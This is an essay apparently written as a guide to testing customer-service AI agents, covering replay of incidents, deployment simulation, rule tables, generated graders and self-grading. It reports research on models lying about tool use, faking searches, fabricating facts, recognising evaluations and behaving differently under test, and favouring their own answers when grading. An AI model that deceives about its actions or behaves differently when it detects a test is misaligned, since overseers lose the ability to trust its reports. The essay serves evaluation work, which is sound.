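Suppose the shop adds an instruction to check the payment ledger after a timeout before paying again. When it replays the blender incident up to the timeout, the new version correctly queries the ledger for order 6120. The old version never made that query, so the recording contains no response to it, and the test result depends on how the harness handles unrecorded calls.

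| Harness's response to the unmatched query | What the agent receives | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Return the next saved result | "Refund of $60 succeeded", from the second payment | The agent tells Omar he has his money, and the test passes although the agent never saw the ledger |
| Stop with an error | Nothing | The full run gets no verdict, but the log shows a ledger query where the old version paid |
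| Query the live ledger | Today's entries, with both payments and any correction | The agent faces a situation that did not exist during the conversation |
| Ask a model to invent a result | Possibly an empty ledger | The agent pays again, and the test fails a correct repair |
| Query a restored copy of the ledger | One $60 payment | The agent tells Omar that the money is on its way, and the end-state check finds one payment |

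Stopping is the best default, provided the shop counts the result as inconclusive and not as a failure. The shop can still judge the agent's first decision, because the query shows that the agent did not immediately pay again. To test the rest of the conversation, the shop needs the restored ledger.

It should also build a twin case in which the first payment actually failed, so the ledger is empty and the agent should pay. Both cases should end with exactly one payment, so an agent that never retries after a timeout fails the twin case.

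Yang Song argues that recorded results stop being valid once the agent departs from the recorded path. Yang Song accepts simulated tools as a substitute but wants a limited live release to confirm any improvement, because a simulator and a grader can miss the same problems.

Agents can also depart from a recorded run when nobody has changed them. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared 2,957 runs in which agents assessed compliance alerts or handled data errors, using synthetic cases and simulated tools. In one data-error setup, the agent reached the same decision in every trial on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in every trial on only 26%. In some compliance cases, an agent repeated its tool sequence but reached different decisions. One agent's tool sequences were identical across trials because it never called a tool.

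*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and more detailed records. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 cases three times. For each case, agreement is the share of runs that gave the most common result, so with three runs it cannot fall below 33%.

| What the runs had to share | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
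| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always escalated the problem to a person. But it worded one lookup differently, so one run found no history while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases. A test that required the recorded calls word for word would often reject an agent whose decisions had not changed. Looking up recorded responses by a key that includes free text will also often find no match. These figures cover synthetic cases and don't establish which differences were harmful, so they are a reason to inspect runs but don't give an error rate.

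Perfect agreement between runs can also hide an incomplete recording. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call, or all of them, from the records of 48 runs. The damaged records still agreed perfectly because each had lost the same part. A check for required tool names caught the damage in 24 runs, and comparison with a separate log of completed calls caught it in all 48. The shop could similarly compare its recordings with the payment system's log.

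The harness in these studies is called the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness. Faithfulness originally meant that the evidence an agent retrieved supported its decision. An earlier abstract of *Replayable Financial Agents* reported a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and faithfulness, but the "faithfulness score" in the original logs recorded only whether a decision matched the label the case's author assigned. The current version drops the correlation and does not measure faithfulness. The study therefore gives no reason to think that more deterministic agents have better evidence for their decisions.

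### From one incident to a standing test

Some incidents require fixing a tool rather than the model's behavior. Chronicle handles these with what Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay, in which the developer chooses which steps to run again and the harness plays back the rest from the recording. In one of their six incidents, the model requested a refund whose amount came from the order number. The harness plays back that request and runs the current payment tool on it. The test fails with the original tool, which pays the refund, and passes with a repaired tool, which rejects the refund because it exceeds a cap.

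The tests gave the right verdicts on all six incidents and accepted harmless edits. Full playback failed even the repaired tools, because it kept returning the old tool's unsafe result.

Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and replaced the model with a fixed stand-in, so the perfect score shows only that the mechanism works. In a more informative experiment, they made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The tests caught 51, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. Another 110 made no difference on the one input in each recording, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The remaining 31 affected details that the tests were designed not to check.

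A test built from a single incident is therefore likely to catch the same failure if it recurs, but likely to miss similar ones. Replaying a $6,000 refund can show that the shop's tool has a cap, but not whether the cap is $100 or $1,000. The shop should add refunds of $100 and $101 to check whether the cap is $100.

When an incident depends on the model's choice, the shop must first measure how often the old version fails. To use invented figures, suppose the unrepaired agent pays twice in 16 of 20 replays of the blender timeout. If the repair had no effect, the chance of five clean replays would be about 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,000. But if the old agent had paid twice in only one of the 20, five clean replays would happen 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time without any repair, and the shop would need 59 clean replays to bring that chance below 5%. Yang Song recommends three to five trials per case, all of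 which must pass when the case concerns safety. That is enough when the old agent fails in 16 of 20 replays, but far too few when it fails in only one.

The test should then check for the harm, here more than one payment for the same refund, without prescribing the agent's steps. Before adding the test to the regression suite, the shop confirms that the old version fails it and that a valid alternative passes, such as handing the conversation to an employee who can see the ledger.

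Yang Song's rule is to keep every such case permanently once the repair is in place. A team may update or retire an obsolete case after a review, but it may not drop one because a new version fails it. For example, if the shop in the blender test later buys a payment system that recognizes duplicate requests, the recorded timeout may no longer represent anything that can happen, and someone has to decide whether to keep the case.

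### Forecasting from ordinary traffic

A collection of incidents covers only the failures that somebody noticed. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation applies fixed-prefix replay to ordinary conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who had allowed their data to be used this way. They excluded enterprise customers and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

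To forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, Williams and colleagues had it write replies in conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, and graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After improving the simulation, they registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

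The table gives some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast of its rate was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a rate too low by a factor of about three. For lying about tools, however, the simulation predicted a threefold rise that could not have been inferred from the old rate.

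Williams and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's ordinary evaluation, Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. It covers only disallowed content, such as hate or self-harm. The observed rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models in 13 cases, nine of them from the retrospective forecasts. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. The blind forecasts of 20 April predicted GPT-5.4's actual rates better than Challenging Prompts did in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected an error that had made Challenging Prompts look weaker than it was. With the correction, the simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), a result the team does not treat as confirmatory.

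The other alternative was to assume that the rates would stay the same. The simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), so the main registered hypothesis was not supported. The simulation did better in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, winning in 8 of 11. A developer would care most about those categories, but cannot know before the release which ones they will be.

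Across the three forecast releases, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehavior are nearly a hundred times as common as others, and a forecast that captured only these large differences would also correlate strongly.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own traffic and compared the results with what it had actually done. The errors came mainly from differences in the software and tools around the model, and less from changes in users' conversations between the two releases. Without the software and tool differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This suggests that the shop should make its simulated tools more realistic before collecting more conversations.

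The same model graders labelled the simulated replies and, after release, the real ones, so an accurate forecast shows that the simulation predicted the graders' later verdicts. If the graders missed half of all lies about tools in both sets, the forecast could still look perfect. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, but for misbehavior such as fabricated facts, these graders also rely on the evaluated model's written reasoning to reveal what it was doing.

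The method can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a one-in-10-million failure is unlikely to appear in a million simulated conversations. When they checked GPT-5.4's real traffic for new kinds of misbehavior, they set a detection threshold of about 1 in 35,000 and found nothing new. A behavior at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. This calculation depends on the audit noticing anything that appears at least ten times. In a retrospective test, their audit of simulated conversations did find calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI says the lowest rate it could measure for a behavior in these experiments was 1 in 200,000 messages.

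The refund shop would reach its own floor much sooner. If a double payment happened once in 20,000 conversations, four weeks of traffic would contain two on average, with a 14% chance of none. Replaying the blender incident tests this rare situation directly.

### Evaluation awareness

Another advantage of recorded situations over written ones is that models find them harder to recognize as tests. A model's recognition that it is being evaluated, called evaluation awareness, can distort results if the model behaves better, or just differently, when it expects to be checked.

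Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs in a fresh session and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional evaluations, including SWE-bench, the figure was at least 98.9%. The model's reasoning cited obvious signs such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py`.

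A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it during the task, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. In tests for scheming, which look for covert pursuit of the model's own aims, it stated that it was in an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. A broader measure, which counted any reasoning about oversight, gave 62% for the scheming tests, 0.12% for real conversations and 0.076% for simulated ones. Neither search would detect a model that recognized a test without writing it down.

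These results come from ChatGPT conversations, where the harness only had to produce one more reply. An agent has more chances to notice that it is being tested, because each invented tool result can look unrealistic.

### Simulated tools and public conversations

For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools while GPT-5.5 acted as the agent. The simulator had the original run, a copy of the code, a searchable collection of earlier tool results, and read-only access to some live services. It could run commands on the copied code and return the real output. For other calls, it reused the original result if the call was identical to one in the original run, and produced a plausible variation if the call was similar.

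Williams and colleagues tested realism by having another GPT-5.4-based model pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. When the simulator had no extra help, the detector picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all the aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The result depends on how good the detector is at spotting fakes, although the team improved the simulator and the detector in turn over eight rounds. A convincing tool result can also be wrong. In the blender incident, an empty ledger and a ledger with one payment look equally realistic, but only one leads to the right test. The team acknowledges that the original run is less useful to the simulator when the new model takes a substantially different path.

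People outside OpenAI cannot sample its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

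Outside auditors usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. WildChat contains chats but no agent tool calls, so an outside auditor of the refund agent would still need recordings from the shop.

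## Writing rule tables, by hand or with a model

A replay test covers one situation, while a rule can apply to every conversation the refund agent has. The shop can run a rule table over finished trajectories to compare versions of the agent, and can also run it live to stop a payment before the money moves.

### What a rule needs

A rule has a trigger, a condition and a consequence. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules in this form. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is that the agent is about to make a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the consequence is that the user must confirm. A rule can also stop the run, take a preset action or have the model reconsider.

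The condition is usually the hard part of writing a rule, because a program can test a condition only against evidence the program can read. Here are five invented rules for the refund agent.

| Rule | Trigger | Condition | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Agent calls the refund tool | The amount is above $100 | The call itself | Block the call |
| Identity | Agent calls the refund tool | The order's owner has not passed an identity check in this conversation | Identity-check log | Block the call |
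| Second payment | Agent calls the refund tool | The shop has already paid a refund on this order | Payment ledger | Block the call and alert an employee |
| Late delivery | Agent looks up an order more than 30 days old | The courier delivered it more than a week late | The courier's tracking record | Pass the conversation to an employee |
| Explanation | Conversation ends | The agent did not explain its decision clearly | The messages, but no program can measure clarity | A model grader or an employee reads them |

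A check can settle only the amount rule from the refund call alone. The identity and second-payment rules need a record of earlier events, as is common in customer service. *PolicyGuard* (2026) breaks the airline policy in τ²-bench into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them (67.4%) depend on the conversation or on an earlier tool result. A check that reads only the arguments of the current call could settle at most a third of those requirements.

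The source of the evidence matters too. The second-payment rule has to read the ledger because, in the blender incident, the tool result showed only a timeout. The late-delivery rule depends on another company's data, which may be missing. A program that treats a missing record as "delivered on time" will wrongly turn some customers away, so the rule needs a third result, "undetermined", that also sends the case to an employee.

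The shop could replace the explanation rule with one that a program can test, such as a rule that refusals must mention the purchase date and the 30-day limit. That might be worth checking, but it is a different requirement, because a message can contain both facts and still leave the customer unsure what was decided.

### Legitimate exceptions

Rules are fast, and they give the same verdict every time. In tests by Wang and colleagues, checking a rule's conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a coding agent's run took about 25 seconds. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates τ²-bench's policies into Datalog, a logic language, and reports a median delay below one millisecond with 32 agents running at once. Anyone at the shop can also read a rule and see why it blocked a payment. The rules check the ledger, which a customer cannot change by telling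 a sad story.

Rules also block things they shouldn't. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that controls a robot arm. Without rules, the agent carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, and with rules it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of these hazards, so this result doesn't show how the rules would handle hazards outside those descriptions.

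False alarms were more common with a coding agent. The rules flagged 333 programs across 25 kinds of risk, and the researchers judged 58 of them (17%) harmless and let them run. These included all 24 programs flagged for "unsafe deserialization", which means loading saved data in a way that can execute hidden code.

The refund agent's second-payment rule has the same weakness. If the toaster that Dana Reyes kept fails a week later, the policy allows a $55 refund, but the rule blocks it because the shop has already refunded her kettle. The shop could narrow the rule to block only a second payment for the same item, which would still stop the double payment for the blender. But it would also block the second refund for a customer who bought two identical kettles and returned them on different days. Each correction makes the rule longer and still leaves an exception, though a rarer one.

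A person or a model grader can recognize an exception that nobody wrote down, but can also be persuaded to accept one that doesn't exist. For payments, a reasonable compromise is a strict rule that sends the case to an employee instead of refusing it outright. The shop can then count how often employees overrule it. If they approve 30 of 40 blocked second payments (invented figures), the rule's condition is too broad.

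### Can a model tell which rules a program can check?

Someone has to separate the requirements a program can check from those that need judgment. The shop can easily do this by hand for five rules, but a bank's agent may face thousands, so it is tempting to have a model sort them.

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can tell which requirements are "decidable", meaning that a fixed procedure could get the exact answer from stated facts, and which need "judgment". For example, "logs are retained for twenty-four months" is decidable, but "the disclosure is adequate" needs judgment. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each labeled 832 single requirements from six collections. Including repeats with different instructions and wording, the study collected about 22,000 labels.

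On clear cases the models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 between pairs of models. Kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on requirements from the EU AI Act and from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, and to between 0.38 and 0.64 on 73 requirements from the rules of a working credit agent. The models also made different kinds of mistakes.

| Model | Regulations: judgment labelled decidable | Regulations: decidable labelled judgment | Agent rules: judgment labelled decidable |
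|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

Labelling a judgment requirement as decidable is more dangerous than the reverse, because the program returns a verdict that looks like any other and nobody learns that the real question went unexamined. The reverse error wastes a model call, which is visible on the bill. GPT-4o almost never labelled judgment requirements as decidable on regulations but did so most often on the agent rules, so a model's low rate of this error on one kind of text doesn't reliably predict its rate on another.

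Rhodes attributes this to agent rules looking as if a program could check them. One rule forbids the agent to set the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. A program can easily read the field, but the agent fills it in, so it shows only what the agent claimed, not whether the customer consented. The refund agent's identity rule avoids this problem because the verification tool writes the log.

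More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples, the models agreed on 71 regulatory requirements they had previously disagreed on, but only 57.7% of those answers were correct. Answering "decidable" for all 71 would have scored 74.6%. On the agent rules, the share of requirements the models disagreed on stayed at 33%.

A unanimous vote is not enough either. When all four models called a regulatory requirement decidable, they were right 97% of the time, largely because their biases ran in different directions. When they all called a requirement in the agent rules decidable, they were right 83% of the time, but 67% of all requirements in those rules were decidable.

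Another idea is to write a program for each requirement and trust it if its verdicts match a model grader's. But a program can match the grader even on a requirement that no program can settle. Rhodes tested the idea on 173 requirements from the EU AI Act. In 43 cases the program met the strictest standard of agreement, and 79.1% of those requirements were decidable by a program. For 16 of the 43, however, the grader's verdict never varied, so a program could match it by always giving the same answer. Among the other 27, 66.7% were decidable, barely above the 62.2% expected without any test.

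Rhodes's own method, COVER, first asks the four models for nominations and then tests the program written for each requirement. The program must do more than hand the whole question back to a model, and it may read only fields that the agent cannot write. Its verdict must change when a relevant field changes, but not when the record is merely reworded. On the agent rules, COVER accepted 20 requirements, three of them wrongly, while the unanimous vote accepted 41, seven of them wrongly. COVER was therefore slightly more precise but had much lower coverage, and Rhodes says it missed its target. COVER also cannot detect whether a program covers the whole requirement, and in one case the program checked only one of the requirement's three clauses.

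The figures for agent rules are less reliable than they look. Only 24 of the 73 requirements counted as needing judgment, and the original rule set had marked 20 of those for both a program and a judge. If those 20 count as decidable, only four judgment requirements remain, of which GPT-4o mislabelled three and Opus one. For the regulations, another model supplied the reference labels, although a smaller test against one person's labels found similarly weak agreement. The four models tested are also old. Rhodes later added a reasoning model, which did worse, but it was a small one, so its result is weak evidence about current frontier models.

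Rhodes recommends that people settle the boundary "in advance" instead of asking a model again at every action. This is hardest for companies that enforce thousands of rules written by a regulator. The shop wrote its own policy, so it can mark each requirement once for checking by a program, a program with outside data, or a grader, and review the marks when the policy changes.

### Rules that a model drafts

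Once a person has drawn that boundary, a model can still save work by drafting the rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from a description of the agent, three sample rules and, for two of the three agents, examples of risky tasks. On new cases, the rules caught 87.26% of risky code, and they prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

Some drafts were too broad. Given the vague requirement not to pour liquids where this would be unsafe, o1 banned all pouring, even watering a houseplant. Other drafts were too narrow, such as a rule to protect configuration files that covered only the files named in the examples. A test set for a drafted rule should therefore include a harmless action that resembles the forbidden one and a harmful action that the prompt did not mention.

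Models can write rules well from a precise policy. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned τ²-bench's airline policy into 16 rules in a single call, and the rules gave the right verdict on 32 of 33 hand-written cases. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted rules from three customer-service policies, people corrected them, and the researchers then froze them. The 45 rules cover only the parts of the policies that a program can enforce on tool calls. Two are stricter than the policies, and the study counts the calls they block separately. The shop should do the same with any rule it deliberately makes stricter than its policy, since a call blocked by that rule would not show that the agent had broken the policy.

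### Programs in place of model graders

A model can also write the program that grades the work. The model runs once, to write the program, which then gives every verdict. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) argue that such programs should replace model graders because they are cheaper, less biased and open to inspection. They had GPT-4o write 52 programs that score an answer on qualities such as structure, relevance and readability, and combined the scores to choose the better of two answers. Writing the programs cost about five cents, compared with an estimated $133 to $300 for having GPT-4o judge each dataset.

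The savings are real, but the accuracy results don't support replacing a language model judge with programs. Huang and colleagues trained a small model on each set of verdicts. On two datasets, the models trained on the programs' verdicts were right 72.82% and 63.26% of the time, compared with 82.88% and 74.47% for those trained on a language model's verdicts. The paper emphasizes better results on a set of difficult chat comparisons, but one of these results was 40.57% against 38.38%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of the programs also reward words such as "therefore" and "however", which an agent could add without improving its answer.

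Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) set a more modest aim in a follow-up, *Codifying the Judge*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 programs and kept the best for each of five datasets. These were right 78.11% of the time on average, compared with 85.72% for GPT-5 with reasoning. When the programs disagree, the system can pass the case to a model grader. People can also edit the programs. After a coding agent removed the bonuses for lists and headings, added formatting changed the verdict in 13.74% of cases, down from 23.13%, but the formatted answer won slightly more often than before.

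Programs do better when people have already broken the judgment into narrow questions. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs to grade search results for each topic. The programs answered set questions, such as whether a passage was on the subject and whether it contained an exact answer, and a formula based on the official guidelines turned the answers into a grade. Single programs tended to grade too high, so the system averaged three and rounded down. On three collections, the grades agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5's did, for a one-time cost of $0.17 to $0.49 per topic. Results are less predictable when programs grade long answers. In *ExecRubrics* (2026), programs made from written rubrics scored from 23% below a model-based grader to 21% above it, depending on the dataset and on which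 model wrote them.

### Checks written before anyone attempts the task

Veritas, a system by Zhang and colleagues, has a model write a checking program for a task before any agent attempts it. Veritas gives the model the task, the starting environment and three aids, but no reference solution.

An evidence list states what the program can read. For τ²-bench, the list covers the conversation and the database before and after the run, and for Terminal-Bench it covers only the files left at the end. If nothing on the list can show whether a requirement was met, the model must leave that requirement unchecked rather than invent a substitute. As with golden examples, a database record takes precedence over anything the agent said.

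One banking task shows why that precedence matters. Zhang and colleagues took a correct run and deleted the call that recorded the customer's identity check. A program written without the three aids still passed the run, because the customer had given a date of birth in the conversation. The program from Veritas looked for a new record in the database, found none, and failed the run.

The second aid is a searchable library of 19,603 domain rules, for requirements that the task doesn't state. In one airline task, a customer wanted to use her free baggage allowance. Without the library, Claude Code found no bags on existing basic-economy bookings, concluded that the allowance was zero, and wrote a program that rejected a correct booking. With the library, it found a rule from another task that tied the allowance to membership, and correctly inferred one bag. About 96% of the library concerns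 finance and law. The 775 airline and banking entries come from τ²-bench itself, so their benefit may not carry over to a field without such material. For the shop, the equivalent is its own refund policy.

Finally, nine authoring principles cover how to write the program. Several match the advice for golden examples, such as checking results rather than the method. Another principle is that each comparison should be as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. For example, the program might check the type of an error but not its exact wording.

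Zhang and colleagues compared the programs' verdicts with those of the official tests, only on tasks and attempts where they had found the official verdict reliable. The table gives Cohen's kappa, with a missing verdict counted as an error. GLM-5.2 wrote all the programs.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
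| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The team developed Veritas on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks scored here and added Terminal-Bench only after settling the design, so the Terminal-Bench score of 0.47 is probably the best guide to how Veritas would do on unfamiliar work. Veritas's lead on τ²-bench is also smaller than the 0.08 difference between two runs of the runner-up, Claude Code. With GPT-5.6 as the writer, OpenAI's own scaffold did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the team could compare them.

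Most errors the delivered programs made were false fails, meaning they rejected correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, the programs from Veritas rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of damaged solutions that the official tests also rejected, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Only 7 of 189 attempts received no verdict, so missing verdicts caused few of these errors. Official tests tend to make the opposite error, accepting incorrect solutions.

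One cause is that the model has no correct attempt to test its program on, so it can turn a guess into a requirement. In a Terminal-Bench task about protein sequences, programs written without the three aids predicted the answer and required an exact match. Their predictions were wrong, so they rejected the only correct solution. Veritas checked only the format and one property that every answer had to have. This accepted the right solution and rejected the damaged ones, but a plausible wrong answer in the right format would also have passed. Most attempts in the study were reference solutions, empty runs or deliberately damaged work, and real agents' mistakes may be harder to catch.

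The other cause is that a run usually has to satisfy every condition in the program, so each added condition raises the chance of a false fail. If each condition independently rejected 5% of correct runs (an invented figure), a program with ten conditions would pass about 60% of correct runs (0.95¹⁰), and one with thirty would pass about 21%.

On τ²-bench, a plain scaffold called OpenCode reached a kappa of 0.56. Kappa fell to 0.25 with the evidence list and the rule library but without the authoring principles, and reached 0.79 with all three. The library gave the model more things to check, and without the principles the model wrote more conditions and made them too strict. The principles were also less effective without the library, since removing only the library lowered kappa from 0.79 to 0.47.

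The shop already has reference solutions, which Zhang and colleagues deliberately withheld from their model. If a generated program rejects one of these solutions, the failed condition will usually show which guess to remove.

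## What happens when an agent grades its own work

The easiest grader to set up is the agent itself. It already has the customer's request, the tool results and its own replies in context, so the shop only has to add a message asking whether the refund was right. Arkeus objects that the model brings the same biases to the review. This objection combines three effects that researchers can measure separately, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the others.

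Suppose the refund agent pays Dana Reyes $95 instead of the $40 for her kettle and then approves its own work.

| Effect | Why the agent approves the $95 refund | What would reveal the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | It misread her request, and it misreads it again when it checks | It also approves the refund when a different agent made it |
| Self-preference | It favors work that it produced | It passes its own faulty refunds more often than equally faulty ones by other models |
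| Self-attribution | The refund stands in the conversation as its own earlier action | It rejects the same refund when someone pastes it into a new conversation |

Opening a new conversation can remove self-attribution, but it doesn't give the model any knowledge that it lacked when it made the payment.

### Can a model correct its own answers?

Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models asked to reconsider their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve it and sometimes made it worse. Some earlier successes had depended on telling the model when its answer was wrong, which a grader has to find out for itself. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself from its own feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction. In the same year,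 Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4's results on puzzles and planning problems got worse when it critiqued its own answers and better when an exact checker critiqued them.

Newer models do better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer a question, reconsider, and answer again, with no tools or hints. The largest gains came on a logic puzzle called SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy every part of a formula. Checking a proposed set of values is easier than finding one. Accuracy rose from 75.64% to 93.59% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 34.62% to 64.96% for Mistral Large. Each model turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases.

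On harder questions with no easy check, reviewing the answers did about as much harm as good. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, its score rose from 11% to 13.5%, but it abandoned about three quarters of the answers it had originally gotten right, which is more like guessing again than finding mistakes.

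The strongest model in the study, Gemini Pro, improved only slightly on these questions. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models already correct themselves while reasoning, which leaves fewer errors for a separate review to catch. They also describe a warning sign that developers could monitor, which is a review that changes nearly every answer. Such a review is no more selective than one that approves everything. In a word game, Haiku changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

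These results don't show why a model missed the mistakes it missed. It may not have known better, or it may have had the knowledge and not used it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and then measuring how often the model still reached the right answer. The gap between the two is the blind spot:

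blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in its own reply) / (success with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply (invented figures) has a blind spot of 65%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already contained much of the knowledge needed to correct the error. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models without reasoning training can recover from errors inserted into their reasoning.

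Tsui found a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one, in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This is probably because ordinary instruction datasets contain almost no examples of mistakes being corrected, while reasoning datasets contain many. The blanket claim that a model cannot see its own mistakes is therefore out of date, at least for mistakes that someone else has planted.

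Mistakes that a model makes unprompted are a harder case. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This is a minimum for how often a model had the knowledge to catch an error but failed to use it. It also suggests that hiding who made a mistake usually won't be enough, because the model often makes the same mistake when it reads someone else's work. This shared error is the part of Arkeus's objection that holds up best.

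### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A model that prefers its own answers may have better answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this preference reflects merit or bias, using math problems, factual questions and short programs, whose answers software can verify. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, and each comparison ran twice with the order swapped.

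Most of the strong models' self-preference was justified. When the largest Qwen model chose its own math answer over a rival's and only one of the two was correct, its choice was correct 96.57% of the time. But when only the rival's answer was correct, the model still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because the model was seldom wrong. Stronger models generally made fewer errors but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

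Chen and colleagues also found that models that did badly at a task tended to be bad at grading it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three kinds of task. This is a problem for their measure of harmful preference. When a model's own answer is wrong, the question is by construction one that the model finds hard, so it might vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions the grader had got wrong, replaced its answers with another model's wrong answers, and measured how often the grader voted for those. They counted as self-preference only the amount by which the grader favored its own wrong answers over the other model's. On math problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave 32.9% of its vote to its own wrong answers and slightly more to other models' wrong answers.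 In reproductions of four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, the grader's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

That average shouldn't be applied to a strong grader, because the bias that remained after the control was mostly in larger models. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong math answers 54.1% of its vote, and 20 points of that remained, although the comparison covered only 20 questions. On factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B kept an excess of 23.3 points across 58 questions. The models in these experiments are also old by now.

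The control mainly helps the shop choose a remedy. If a grader picks wrong answers because it can't do the task, its verdicts are bad whether or not it is biased, and replacing it with another model of the same ability would help little.

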